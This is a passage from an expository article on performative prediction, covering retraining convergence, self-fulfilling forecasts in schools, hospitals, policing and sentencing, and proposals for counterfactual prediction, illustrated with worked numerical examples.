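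The paper sets out two standards for a good model. A performatively stable model is one that has the lowest error on the data its own use produces. A performatively optimal model is one that has the lowest error when every candidate model is judged on the data that it would itself produce. In symbols, a stable θ* and an optimal θ° satisfy:

θ* minimises the average error of θ on *D*(θ*)

θ° minimises the average error of θ on *D*(θ)

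Developers can check whether a model is stable by retraining it on current data and seeing whether it changes, but this doesn't test whether it is optimal, because current data do not show how people would react to a model that nobody has used. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, since the data that result from using a stable model never give a reason to change it.

### When retraining settles down

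Suppose a school publishes a single prediction θ of its pupils' chance of passing an exam. A higher prediction encourages pupils, so each pupil's actual chance of passing is 0.2 + 0.5θ. The error for a pupil is the squared difference between θ and the result, which is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. On any fixed set of results, the prediction with the lowest average squared error is the share who passed, so retraining means publishing last year's pass rate. If the school starts with a prediction of 0, 20% of pupils pass. It then publishes 0.2 and 30% pass, so it publishes 0.3 and 35% pass. Later predictions are 0.35, 0.375 and so on, approaching 0.4. At 0.4, 40% pass, so retraining no longer changes the prediction.

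Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining always settles in this way if

ε < γ/β

and the error meets two conditions that define γ and β. The number γ measures how sharply the error curves upwards as the settings move away from their best values. The error has to curve by at least γ everywhere, a condition called strong convexity. The number β limits how much the slope of the error can change when a data point moves by one unit, a condition called smoothness. If ε is below γ/β, there is exactly one stable model, and each round of retraining reduces the distance to it to at most εβ/γ of what it was.

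In the exam example, the slope of the squared error is 2(θ − result). It rises by 2 when θ rises by 1, so γ is 2. It changes by 2 when a result changes from fail to pass, so β is also 2. Raising the prediction by 0.1 raises the pass rate by 0.05, so ε is 0.5. The ratio εβ/γ is therefore 0.5, and the distance from 0.4 halves every year, starting at 0.4 and falling to 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05.

The proof compares what happens after the use of two different models whose settings are a distance *d* apart:

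1. The two models produce data that differ by at most ε*d*, by the definition of sensitivity.
2. This difference in the data changes the slope of the average error by at most βε*d*.
3. The slope rises by at least γ for each unit of distance from the best settings, so the best settings for the two sets of data are at most (εβ/γ)*d* apart.

If εβ/γ is less than 1, retraining brings any two models closer together, so by Banach's fixed-point theorem, repeated retraining converges to the same model from any starting point. The argument assumes unlimited data and a complete refit each time. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, later work reached the same conclusion for developers who adjust the model a little after every new case, under slightly stronger assumptions. Developers can also make many adjustments privately before releasing an update, which reduces the number of releases but requires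 more data.

Retraining can fail to settle if any one of the assumptions is missing. Perdomo and colleagues give an example without strong convexity. The setting θ lies between −1 and 1, the outcome is εθ, and the error is proportional to the outcome times θ. If θ is 1, the outcome is positive, so retraining changes θ to −1. The outcome is then negative, so retraining changes θ back to 1. θ alternates between −1 and 1 forever, however small ε is.

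A cut-off can cause the same trouble. To adapt another of their examples, suppose that pupils with a predicted chance of passing of 0.5 or less get tutoring and all pass, while those with a higher prediction get none and all fail. If a school starts by predicting 0 for everyone, they all pass, so it predicts 1 the next year. Then everyone fails, so it goes back to 0. No prediction is stable. The error is lowest at 0.5, where everyone passes although the school gave them only an even chance.

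### Learning and steering

In the first exam example, retraining settles at 0.4, but a lower prediction would be more accurate. If *p* is the chance of passing, the average error is *p*(1 − θ)² + (1 − *p*)θ². Replacing *p* with 0.2 + 0.5θ reduces this to 0.2 + 0.1θ, so the error once the prediction is published rises with θ.

| Published prediction | Pupils who pass | Error on the previous year's results | Error in use |
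|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (start) | 20% | – | 0.200 |
| 0.2 | 30% | 0.160 | 0.220 |
| 0.3 | 35% | 0.210 | 0.230 |
| 0.35 | 37.5% | 0.228 | 0.235 |
| 0.4 (stable) | 40% | 0.240 | 0.240 |
| 1 | 70% | – | 0.300 |

Each new prediction fits the previous year's results better than the one it replaces, but has a higher error in use. The most accurate choice is to tell all pupils they are certain to fail. This is wrong for the 20% who pass, but it makes the results easier to predict because most pupils then fail. A school that wanted as many passes as possible would publish a prediction of 1, even though this has the highest error in the table.

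Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use this kind of case to separate learning, which fits a model to people as they are now, from steering, which lowers the error by changing what people do. They split a new model's error in use into its error on today's data and the change in that error once people react. Suppose the school changes its prediction from 0.4 to 0. On today's pupils, 40% of whom pass, the new prediction has an error of 0.40, compared with 0.24 for the current one. When the pupils react and the pass rate drops to 20%, the error falls by 0.20, to 0.20. This is lower than the current 0.24, and the whole improvement comes from steering.

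Steering can also widen differences between groups. To put numbers on an example from Perdomo and colleagues, suppose that when a model predicts 50% for everyone, 60% of pupils pass at one school and 40% at another. Each point added to a prediction raises the chance of passing by 0.2 points, and the model's predictions for the two schools must be equally far from 50%. The stable model predicts 62.5% and 37.5%, which match the actual pass rates. The optimal model predicts 66.7% and 33.3%, while the actual pass rates are 63.3% and 36.7%. The optimal model exaggerates the difference between the schools, but its error is slightly lower (0.2333 against 0.2344) because its predictions push both pass rates further from 50%.

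These examples matter to the debate over the value-free ideal, in which accuracy is the standard example of an epistemic value. Choosing the more accurate of two models looks purely epistemic when both describe the same facts. When the predictions change the facts, it can also mean choosing between a 20% and a 40% pass rate. Developers can make their value judgement explicit by building the outcome they want into the measure of error, for instance by penalising every fail. A developer who minimises squared error in use may make a value judgement without noticing.

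How much steering is possible depends on how much influence the predictor has. Fybish and Susnjak credit Moritz Hardt and colleagues with a measure of this, performative power, which is the largest average change in people's behaviour that a firm could cause by changing its predictions or rankings. In symbols, it is

the maximum over *f* of the average over people *u* of distance(*z*(*u*), *z_f*(*u*))

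where *f* is any alternative open to the firm, *z*(*u*) is what person *u* does now and *z_f*(*u*) is what the same person would do under *f*. If the school now publishes 0.4 and could publish anything from 0 to 1, it can raise the chance of passing by 30 percentage points or lower it by 20, so its power over that chance is 30 points. A firm with no performative power can only learn. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner suggest that the measure could inform antitrust investigations, and a later section describes attempts to measure it in practice.

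### Medical models that stay accurate and do harm

Deploying a model once can do harm even if nobody retrains it. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) studies hospitals that use a prediction to decide whom to treat. In its set-up, the hospital used to treat either everyone or no one. It then adopts a model that uses one more fact about each patient, and treats only patients whose prediction is above a threshold.

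The model is judged by a common measure called the AUC. For a model that predicts survival, this is the probability that a randomly chosen survivor has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

Suppose a hospital treats 200 patients, 100 of whom have a certain marker. With treatment, 60 of the patients without the marker survive, as do 40 of those with it. A model correctly predicts these survival rates of 60% and 40%. To save a scarce treatment for people likely to do well, the hospital stops treating anyone with a predicted rate below 50%. Without treatment, only 20 of the patients with the marker survive.

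| | Everyone treated | Only patients above 50% treated |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors without the marker | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Survivors with the marker | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.71 |

Withholding treatment causes twenty more deaths, and it raises the model's AUC because it widens the difference between the groups. Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that this will happen whenever the treatment helps both groups, the hospital used to treat everyone, and it now withholds treatment from patients with a poor prediction, no matter how accurate the model was on the old data. They point to small cell lung cancer, where doctors use prognostic scores to spare patients with a poor outlook the burden of treatment they expect to be futile.

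A useful model can look like a failure for the same reason. Suppose 30 of 100 high-risk patients and 10 of 100 low-risk patients would have a heart attack, and doctors give the high-risk group a drug that cuts its number to 10. The drug prevents 20 heart attacks, but the AUC falls from 0.66 to 0.50. A hospital therefore can't tell from a change in AUC whether a model has helped unless it also knows which patients it treated before using the model and whether the model predicts a good or bad outcome. US regulators plan to monitor medical software after release, but van Amsterdam and colleagues note that these plans seem to focus on predictive performance.

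A model is calibrated if its predictions match the observed rates, so that, for instance, 40% of the patients with a predicted survival rate of 40% survive. The model in the table was calibrated before the hospital used it but not afterwards, when only 20% of that group survived. Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that a model calibrated on the old data stays calibrated in use only if, for every kind of patient, either the treatment decision does not change or the treatment does not affect the outcome. A hospital might therefore welcome stable calibration as a sign of safety when it means that the model had no effect on outcomes. If the model loses calibration, outcomes have changed, but they may have improved or worsened.

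The proof covers a model with only two kinds of patient, each with its own prediction. A real model may give many kinds of patient the same score. If new treatment decisions save some of these patients and harm others, their average outcome can stay the same, and the model can remain calibrated even though it has changed who lives. Unchanged calibration is therefore weaker evidence that such a model had no effect on outcomes.

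### Calibration under any response

A calibrated prediction can still change the outcome it predicts. The school's stable prediction of 0.4 is perfectly calibrated in use, although only 20% would pass if the school published 0. Van Amsterdam and colleagues' theorem about medical models doesn't cover this case, because it requires calibration both before and after a model is put into use, and the prediction of 0.4 would have failed a check against the earlier results.

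Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that developers can always find predictions that are calibrated in use, however people's outcomes respond. Unlike the 1954 result, this one does not require outcomes to respond continuously to predictions, and it includes an efficient procedure for finding the predictions. It assumes that predictions affect only people's outcomes, not their features, and it allows predictions to be partly random.

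One such procedure handles cases one at a time. Before each prediction, the algorithm looks at earlier cases with similar features and similar predictions, and adds up how far their outcomes were above or below its predictions. It then chooses a prediction at which these past errors cancel out. Whatever the outcomes are, the imbalance between errors above and below grows much more slowly than the number of cases. After *n* cases the developers have *n* slightly different prediction rules, and they pick one at random to make each later prediction. Miscalibration shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*. The guarantee can cover many subgroups at once, such as pupils of each age at each school. This stronger property is called multicalibration.

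Perdomo also shows that such predictions can be almost worthless. In his example, the chance of an event is one percentage point above the prediction if the prediction is 50% or lower, and one point below it otherwise, so no fixed prediction is right. A forecaster who switches at random between 50% and a number slightly above it is right on average, because the two errors cancel. Only a test that could distinguish these nearly identical predictions would find a fault. But the event is then close to a coin toss, and the predictions have an average squared error of about 0.25, the highest possible in this example. Always predicting 0% would make the event happen 1% of the time, and always predicting 100% would make it happen 99% of the time. The average squared error would be 0.01 in both cases.

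Predictions of 0% and 100% have the same error here, so accuracy is no basis for choosing between them. If the event is a pupil passing an exam, almost everyone fails under one prediction and almost everyone passes under the other.

Choosing among models at random also avoids the difficulty of finding a single stable one. Ioannis Anagnostides and colleagues proved in 2026 that if εβ/γ is greater than 1, finding a single stable model is, in general, PPAD-hard, which makes it at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium of a game. In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) instead let the developer switch at random among several models. They call such a mixture stable if no single model would have had a lower average error on the data the mixture produced. Without assuming anything about how people react, they proved that the models from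 many rounds of ordinary retraining form a stable mixture, provided that each round uses all the data so far and the error is strongly convex.

The tutoring example shows why it helps to keep old data. If a school retrains only on last year's results, its predictions alternate between 0 and 1 forever. If it starts at 0 and retrains on all past results, its next predictions are 1, 0.5, 0.67, 0.5, 0.6 and so on, settling around 0.5. Pupils still get tutoring in some years and not in others, so about half of them pass over time. A mixture can therefore be stable while its effect on pupils varies a lot from year to year, and a school might find it hard to justify that to the pupils who got no tutoring.

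The result also extends to several predictors, such as competing navigation apps that affect the same traffic. Earlier guarantees that retraining would settle required the squares of the apps' εβ/γ ratios to add up to less than 1. Four apps with a ratio of 0.5 each would meet this condition alone but not together, because their squares add up to exactly 1. Farina and Perdomo's mixtures need no such condition. However, Farina and Perdomo leave open when a stable solution will also be a good one, and in the worst cases it has the highest error of all.

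### Strong feedback

If people react strongly enough to predictions, repeated retraining can make the predictions diverge. In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) studies models in which the average outcome equals a fixed part, such as the quality of a video, plus *b* times the prediction. The exam example has this form, with a fixed part of 0.2 and *b* equal to 0.5, so the stable prediction is 0.2/(1 − 0.5) = 0.4.

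Suppose people would watch a video for 1 minute if the platform predicted 0, and each predicted minute adds 3 minutes of viewing because the platform displays the video more prominently. Retraining from 0 gives predictions of 1, 4, 13 and 40 minutes, and they keep growing. Hardt's remedy is regularisation, which adds a penalty for large predictions to the error that training minimises. With a penalty of 5 times the squared prediction, the update becomes (1 + 3 × prediction)/6, and the predictions settle at a third of a minute. If people would watch for 2 minutes at a prediction of 0, the predictions settle at two thirds of a minute.

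Both predictions are far too low, since people watch the videos for 2 and 4 minutes, but their ratio is right, so the better video ranks first. Hardt proves that, with enough regularisation, retraining recovers the relative quality of items even if the platform's influence is much larger than quality's. On this account, a platform where clicks depend 90% on the ranking and 10% on quality would still end up ranking by quality.

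That conclusion depends on the feedback being equally strong for every item. Hardt also shows that the ranking can be wrong when the feedback varies. Without a penalty, a video with a fixed part of 1 and feedback of 0.8 settles at 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 minutes, while one with a fixed part of 2 and feedback of 0.5 settles at 4. The worse video ranks higher because its audience responds more to promotion. Platforms have little reason to expect equal feedback across all their videos, so the result supports the stability of rankings more than their quality.

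Hardt applies the same idea to language models that learn partly from text written by earlier models. If 10% of the text in every round comes from people and the rest from the latest model, the difference between the model and human text shrinks by a tenth each round, and after 22 rounds less than a tenth of it remains. If developers also keep all the old text, the difference still disappears, but more slowly. These results assume unlimited data and a perfect fit in every round. Under those assumptions, a model trained on no human text would stay the same, so the analysis leaves out the losses that concern "model collapse" researchers, such as rare phrases disappearing because they never appear in a finite sample.

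### Memory and unknown reactions

The original framework assumes that a model produces the same data whenever someone uses it, regardless of which models came before. Merton's bank does not fit this assumption, because correcting the rumour after the withdrawals would not bring the bank back. Gavin Brown and colleagues (2022) instead made each round's data a blend of the previous round's data and the current model's effect, and proved that retraining still settles if people are not too sensitive to the model. Farina and Perdomo allow the data to depend on the entire history of models in any way, but they guarantee only that no single fixed model would have done much better over the whole period on the data that actually arose.

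Some data may also be beyond the model's influence. Lee and Zrnic (2026) proved in *Partially Performative Prediction* that if at least a share *a* of the data is unaffected in every round, retraining settles as long as (1 − *a*)εβ/γ is below 1. If half of a school's exam results came from pupils who never saw a prediction, the other pupils could react almost twice as strongly as the original theorem allows.

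A harder problem is that developers usually don't know the distribution map. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe methods that look for an optimal model by trying small changes and watching the error in use. These can get stuck, because that error may have several low points even when the error on fixed data has only one. But developers see more than the error of the model they release. They also see the data it produces, and can calculate how any other model would have done on those data. They still don't know how people would have reacted to the other model.

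*Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when people in the training data react to a model's predictions differently from everyone else. An app's current users might do what it predicts while future users do the opposite. In the worst case, the model looks accurate on the sample just when it is failing in the population. The paper finds a trade-off between changing the world and learning from it, because the more a model changes people, the less it can learn about them from its data.

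In Hardt's set-up, two rounds of retraining are enough to calculate the feedback strength. The school's prediction rises by 0.2 in the first round and by 0.1 in the second. Dividing the second rise by the first gives a feedback strength of 0.5, so the school can go straight to the stable prediction, 0.4. But this works only if nothing else changes. If the second year's exam is harder and 25% pass instead of 30%, the second rise is 0.05, and the school will calculate a feedback strength of 0.25 and a stable prediction of 0.27.

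Once the school has published a prediction of 0.4 for years, no one can tell from its records whether the prediction affects the pass rate. The records show that 40% of pupils pass, which would happen if the chance of passing were 0.2 + 0.5θ, where θ is the published prediction, but also if it were 0.4 whatever the school published. To find out which is true, the school would have to give some pupils a different prediction.

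## Choosing between predictions that would each come true

A developer who knew exactly how people would react to every possible prediction might still be unable to choose one based on accuracy. In an invented example, a company plans to pipe heat from a central plant to the homes in a town. Households share the fixed costs, so most want to join only if many others do, and they look at the company's published forecast before deciding. If the company forecasts that 40% or fewer will join, 20% join. If it forecasts 60% or more, 80% join. Between those forecasts, the share that joins rises by three percentage points for each point added to the forecast.

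| Published forecast | Households that join | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 0.16 |
| 40% | 20% | 0.20 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 60% | 80% | 0.20 |
| 80% | 80% | 0.16 |

The error is calculated as it was for the exam predictions, with joining counted as 1 and staying out as 0. Forecasts of 20% and 80% both come true with an error of 0.16, and no forecast has a lower error. A forecast of 50% would also come true, but its error is 0.25. Accuracy therefore gives the company a reason to reject 50% but no reason to choose between 20% and 80%, even though four times as many households join after a forecast of 80%.

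Retraining doesn't avoid the choice, because the first forecast can still determine how most of the town heats its homes. Suppose households can join or leave every year, and the company always forecasts the previous year's share. If its first forecast is 49%, the next four are 47%, 41%, 23% and 20%. If its first forecast is 51%, the next four are 53%, 59%, 77% and 80%.

In underdetermination, several rules fit the same past loans, and Sterkenburg replied to Johnson that beliefs about the subject can fill that gap in the evidence. But the heating company already knows how the town will respond to every forecast, so no further fact about heating or households would make one of the two forecasts more accurate. It has to choose between them by considering something else, such as household bills, pollution or its own profits.

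### What the argument needs

The example supports the claim that prediction can't be value-neutral once it affects its target, but only under two conditions. First, the forecast has to influence people. If 20% of households would join regardless of what the company published, 20% would be the only correct forecast. Second, more than one forecast must be able to come true if published. In the first exam example of the previous section, only a prediction of 40% came true, so a school determined to publish a true prediction could decide only whether to publish it.

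If 90% of households joined after a high forecast, the forecasts would no longer tie in accuracy, because a forecast of 90% would have the lower error, 0.09. The company could then choose the more accurate forecast, but that would mean choosing whichever outcome was easier to predict, whether or not it was good for the town.

The company could also toss a coin, or publish whichever forecast is closer to what would happen if it published nothing. Neither method requires an opinion about heating. But a resident who worries about pollution can fairly ask why the company left the choice to chance, or why it favoured what would happen without a forecast. The company can't answer either question by citing accuracy, because both forecasts would be accurate if published.

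Some critics have feared that self-fulfilling theories would make truth a matter of choice. Lowe (2018), in *The Significance of Self-Fulfilling Science*, traces one such dispute to experiments published in 1981, in which Marwell and Ames asked people to contribute to a shared fund. Most groups gave between 40% and 60% of what they had, but economics graduate students gave about 20%. Ferraro, Pfeffer and Sutton took such results as a sign that teaching people a theory of self-interest makes them more selfish. Other studies, however, suggest that selfish people are more likely to study economics. Ferraro and colleagues later suggested that rival theories might lead to different futures, giving researchers a chance to help create a better one. Their critics Felin and Foss replied by asking how researchers could choose between theories if not by their truth.

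The philosopher Uskali Mäki thought the worry about truth was misplaced, because a theory's effect on the economy is one more causal connection that social scientists can study. The heating example fits Mäki's view. It is a fact that 20% of households join after a forecast of 20%, and that 80% join after a forecast of 80%. The company has to make a value judgement only when it decides which outcome to bring about.

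### Mistakes that nobody notices

If the company forecasts that 20% will join and 20% do, its records contain no evidence that 80% was possible. King and Mertens (2023), in *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction*, argue that agreement between forecast and outcome can also hide outright mistakes, which they call "errors without error signals".

In one thought experiment, police captains receive daily predictions of where crime will be high. Nobody knows that a software fault has made the predictions essentially random. One captain sends extra patrols to the predicted places, where they record more crime than they otherwise would have. The predictions therefore seem to work, and this captain has no reason to check the software. A second captain uses the predictions only to share out the hardest shifts, without changing how many officers patrol each area. Her records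 don't match the predictions, so she starts looking for a fault. A third captain sends officers away from the predicted places to reduce their stress. They record less crime there than predicted, which gives this captain a reason to check the software too.

King and Mertens call the first captain's error a "process mistake", treating something as beyond your influence when your own actions affect it. She thinks of the crime rate as a fact about the area, although it depends partly on where she sends her patrols. Each month of apparent success may lead her to trust the software more and follow it more closely. This can happen even if nobody retrains the model. If the software company retrains it on her records, the predictions will change as well.

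Checking more of the predictions against the same records would only reassure her. A separate measure of crime, such as a survey of victims, might expose the fault, and so might a comparison with areas where the police ignore the predictions. In medicine, that kind of comparison can be hard to make. King and Mertens describe coma patients for whom a test predicts a poor outcome. If doctors withdraw life support and the patients die, the deaths match the predictions but don't show whether the test was right, however many such deaths there are.

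The heating company's situation is harder to detect in one respect, because an audit that checked only for errors would find none in its 20% forecast. An auditor would also have to ask what would have happened after a different forecast.

### Risk scores that may produce crime

Most of the argument over the COMPAS reoffending score has been about whether it treats different groups fairly. Khosrowi, Ahlers and van Basshuysen (2025), in *We Need to Talk About Self-Fulfilling Predictions*, complain that research on algorithmic fairness has paid little attention to the ethics of predictions that shape outcomes. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen (2023) had already asked, in *Making a Murderer*, whether risk scores might help to cause the crimes they predict. They tell the invented story of Terrell, an 18-year-old with no criminal record who is arrested for possessing drugs with intent to distribute.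 A risk tool gives him a high score, so the judge sentences him to five years in prison rather than probation. A cellmate extorts money from him, and he joins a gang for protection. Within six months of his release, he kills a man who is said to owe the gang money. The prediction was correct, but with a low score he might never have killed anyone.

This can happen in practice only if scores affect sentences. In the Loomis case, a Wisconsin trial court cited COMPAS among its reasons for refusing probation. It later said it would have imposed the same sentence even if it had not considered the scores. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen reply that the court should have asked what it would have done if the scores had been different. The state's supreme court allowed judges to consider such scores as one factor among many.

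For this to happen, prison must also make people more likely to reoffend. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen cite studies that compared similar defendants and found more reoffending among those who went to prison. Possible reasons include lost jobs, broken family ties and contact with other criminals. Such comparisons can mislead if judges based their sentences on warning signs missing from the researchers' data. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen claim only to have shown that the problem is possible, and they don't identify a real case.

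Suppose that of 100 defendants, 30 would reoffend after probation and 50 after prison. A tool trained on the records of former prisoners predicts a 50% risk for each defendant, so judges send them all to prison. Fifty reoffend, so the tool looks perfectly calibrated, although at least 20 of those 50 would not have reoffended after probation.

Khosrowi and van Basshuysen propose a standard called "explainability-in-context". Developers would have to explain how a tool affects courts and defendants, as well as how it calculates a score. The tool should give a separate prediction for each sentence the judge could choose, which in this example would be 30% for probation and 50% for prison. If the two predictions were close, the judge would know that the sentence made little difference to the risk. If they were far apart, a defence lawyer could argue that prison would create the danger the judge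 wanted to prevent.

They also want developers to separate causes of crime from characteristics that predict it only because they used to lead to prison. In their example, judges have been especially likely to imprison people with blue hair. Blue hair then predicts reoffending, but the connection disappears when researchers compare people who received the same sentence. Membership of a violent extremist group would still predict reoffending in that comparison. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen admit that this test is crude, and they knew of no existing tool that could make separate predictions for different sentences. The statisticians who published a British score in 1998 wrote that it took no account of any effect of the sentence. According to the company behind COMPAS, that score strongly influenced the tool's development.

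One objection is that such demands could make risk tools too expensive to build. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen answer that they aren't asking for a moratorium. Without a tool, a judge may still decide that a defendant is dangerous, and that belief can be self-fulfilling in the same way while being harder to examine.

### Pneumonia patients with asthma

Zezulka and Genin (2025), in *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes*, develop the idea of separate predictions into a partial defence of the value-free ideal. They consider predictions that help officials or doctors decide who gets something valuable, such as a hospital bed or a place on a training course. Usually, a model first predicts each person's outcome as accurately as possible, and someone then uses the predictions to decide who gets what.

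Their main medical example comes from a 1997 Pittsburgh study of machine-learning methods for predicting which pneumonia patients would die. The predictions were meant to help doctors decide whom to admit to hospital and whom to treat at home. A history of asthma lowered a patient's predicted risk of death, which made no medical sense because asthma also affects the lungs. This happened because doctors had been sending patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where they did better than other pneumonia patients. If doctors had used the model to admit only high-risk patients, they would have sent people with asthma home, and more of them would have died.

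Nobody had to make a mistake or treat patients unfairly for this to happen. The old records were correct, the hospital's care was good and the model fitted the data. The trouble is that an ordinary forecast includes a guess about treatment. In Zezulka and Genin's notation, the outcome in the records is

*Y* = *Y*¹*D* + *Y*⁰(1 − *D*)

where *Y*¹ is what happens to the patient if admitted and *Y*⁰ is what happens if sent home. *D* is 1 if the doctors admit the patient and 0 if they don't. A model that predicts *Y* mixes the two outcomes according to past practice. For patients with asthma, whom doctors almost always admitted, a low *Y* meant that *Y*¹ was low. Doctors who needed to know *Y*⁰ could easily take it as a sign that these patients would be safe at home.

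An invented example with four groups of 100 patients shows how much the mixture can hide:

| Group | Deaths if admitted | Deaths if sent home | Usual treatment | Ordinary forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (with asthma) | 5 | 20 | Admitted | 5% |
| B | 5 | 5 | Sent home | 5% |
| C | 30 | 30 | Admitted | 30% |
| D | 20 | 30 | Sent home | 30% |

Groups A and B have the same forecast, but sending group A home would cause 15 more deaths, while group B is equally safe at home or in hospital. Groups C and D also have the same forecast, but only group D benefits from admission. Suppose the hospital has 200 beds. If it keeps to its usual practice, 70 patients die. If it admits C and D, the groups with the highest forecasts, 75 die. If it admits A and D, the groups that benefit, 60 die.

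Zezulka and Genin trace the confusion partly to language. "This patient is at high risk" can mean that the patient will probably die unless the doctors act, or that the patient will probably die whatever they do. The first is a reason to admit the patient, and the second may be a reason to give the bed to someone else. An ordinary forecast has a third meaning, that the patient is at high risk if the hospital carries on as usual. This is useful to an insurer but not to a doctor deciding whether to do so.

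### Objections to making the forecast come true

One response to the asthma problem is to look for a forecast that will be right once doctors have acted on it, as the fixed-point theorem suggests. Zezulka and Genin imagine gamblers who bet on which patients will die, and doctors who start using the bets to decide whom to admit. If the gamblers bet that patients with asthma will survive, the doctors send these patients home and more of them die. If the gamblers bet that these patients will die, the doctors give them intensive care and most survive. To win, the gamblers have to name a middling risk that leads to middling care.

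Suppose doctors admit half of the 100 patients in the table's group A when the group's forecast death rate is 12.5%. Of the 50 they admit, 5% die, and of the 50 they send home, 20% die, so the death rate for the whole group is 12.5%. The forecast is accurate when doctors act on it, but two and a half times as many patients die as would if the hospital admitted the whole group. Someone who cared only about matching forecasts to outcomes would have no reason to object.

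Zezulka and Genin conclude that this approach fails even as a way of pursuing knowledge, because it leaves out what the forecast is for. A doctor asks about risk to choose a treatment, so an accurate figure that leads to worse treatment is a poor answer. Their conclusion is fair for hospital admissions but weaker for the election forecasts that Simon studied, since newspapers may publish those mainly to tell readers the likely result.

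### Inductive risk and steering

According to the argument from inductive risk, modellers must consider how much harm a mistake would do. Zezulka and Genin give three reasons for thinking that this doesn't offer enough protection. The first is that the harm depends on decisions nobody has made yet. If a job centre gives training to the people at highest risk of long-term unemployment, underestimating a woman's risk could deprive her of a place, but if the centre decides that high-risk people are beyond help, overestimating her risk could do so. Modellers who don't know which policy the centre will choose can't tell which mistake to guard against.

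Second, the forecasts may influence the choice of policy. If they do, modellers who skew the forecasts to prevent one kind of harm are taking sides in a debate they were supposed to inform.

The third reason applies to predictions that affect their targets. Inductive risk is about the consequences of being wrong. The philosopher Carl Hempel saw no need to guard against the consequences of accepting a true hypothesis, and Heather Douglas has said that scientists should not slant their advice because of what an accurate claim might lead to. A forecast of 12.5% for group A is accurate, so the argument from inductive risk does not cover it, even though patients die because of it.

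A defender of inductive risk could reply that the doctors do make a mistake when they conclude that half of group A can safely go home. That is a good reply, but the mistake is then in a claim about what happens to patients at home, rather than in the forecast. To check that claim, modellers would need the separate predictions that Zezulka and Genin recommend.

Another approach is to steer people by choosing predictions for their good effects. The modellers could announce a 40% risk for group A, knowing that the doctors would then admit everyone in it. Zezulka and Genin object that this manipulates doctors, who should be treated as partners in the decision. The steering may also stop working. In their invented example, modellers want more women in Graz to get job training. Caseworkers there reserve places for people at moderate risk, so the modellers label more women as moderate risk. The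 caseworkers notice that the scores have dropped, suspect that the real risks are higher, and start reserving places for people with low scores, who are more often men.

Steering also requires someone to settle the goal in advance. Suppose one doctor wants to give beds to the patients who would do worst without them, and another wants to save as many lives as possible. With 200 beds, the first would choose groups C and D, and the second would choose A and D. A system that only recommended A and D would be useful to the second doctor, but it would not show the first why group C was missing. Zezulka and Genin make the same criticism of "decision-focused learning", in which developers train a model directly on how good the resulting decisions are. Such a model may choose well by one standard but not provide the information people need to judge its choices by another.

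### Predicting the result of each decision

Zezulka and Genin instead propose counterfactual prediction, which estimates what would happen to a person under each available action. The hospital would give its doctors the two columns of deaths in the table and let them decide whom to admit. The doctor who wants to help the worst-off could then see that admission would not save anyone in group C, and might agree to give those beds to group A.

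They propose two standards for such predictions. A prediction is "decision-supportive" if a person can use it to evaluate the options by their own values, and "discourse-supportive" if everyone in a discussion can use it to evaluate the options by their own values and by each other's. The recommendation to admit A and D meets the first standard for one of the two doctors. The two columns of deaths meet both standards, but they won't always produce agreement. If admission reduced the deaths in group C from 30 to 27, the doctors might still disagree about whether the worst-off should come first, but they would know how many deaths to expect from each choice.

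This is why Zezulka and Genin see their proposal as a defence of a version of the value-free ideal, in which modellers try to make each estimate as accurate as they can and other people decide what to do with it. They want to support democratic debate, and they accept that the ideal can do harm when it makes political choices look like technical ones. For example, an ordinary forecast can make the results of past policy look inevitable, whereas a pair of counterfactual predictions shows that the outcome depends partly on the decision.

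Their proposal works only if announcing the predictions doesn't change the outcomes in the two columns. A doctor who hears that a patient will do well in hospital might become careless, or a patient who overhears a bad prediction might respond worse to treatment. Zezulka and Genin think such effects will usually be small if the person who decides on admission doesn't also treat the patient, and if staff keep the predictions private or explain them tactfully. Many hospitals could probably meet these conditions, but a small clinic where one doctor does everything might not.

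### Which choices remain

Even with counterfactual prediction, modellers must make choices that accuracy can't settle, such as which outcome to predict. The table shows only deaths, so admitting group C looks pointless. If admission spared those patients a great deal of pain, an equally accurate table that measured pain would make admitting them look worthwhile.

Someone must also choose which actions to compare. The table has columns for admission and for going home, but not for going home with daily visits from a nurse. If nurses could bring deaths in group A down to 6, the hospital could use most of those beds for other patients, but nobody would learn this from the table. Zezulka and Genin acknowledge that counterfactual predictions usually cover only a few actions that people have already tried. The choice of columns can therefore favour past practice, though less strongly than an ordinary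 forecast does.

The estimates also need assumptions that ordinary forecasts don't. Each patient either goes home or enters hospital, so no held-out record contains both outcomes. Suppose doctors treated 1,000 patients with asthma and sent home only the 50 who looked healthiest, and that one of those 50 died (2%), compared with 5% of those in hospital. A model that didn't account for how healthy the patients looked would estimate that going home was safer. Methods for estimating individual effects assume that the records contain every important influence on both the treatment and the outcome, and Zezulka and Genin say researchers must justify this assumption case by case.

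The pneumonia example is especially difficult because, if doctors admitted every patient with asthma, the records don't show what happens when such patients go home, which is what the model needs to predict. A randomised trial would provide that data, but it would mean sending patients home when doctors have good reason to think that this could kill them. Modellers would have to rely on medical knowledge or admit that they don't know. Deciding how much evidence is enough again involves inductive risk, because underestimating the danger of going home is much worse than overestimating it.

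Grote and Buchholz (2024) argued that, because of such difficulties, public agencies should often keep to ordinary forecasts. These work well when the decision doesn't affect the outcome, as when someone checks the weather forecast to decide whether to take an umbrella. Sharma and Wilder (2024) found in several real datasets that agencies usually do better by estimating who will benefit than by using risk as a substitute for benefit. Zezulka and Genin leave open how often ordinary forecasts do serious harm. Their case for counterfactual prediction is strongest where the treatment has a large effect and good trial data exist.

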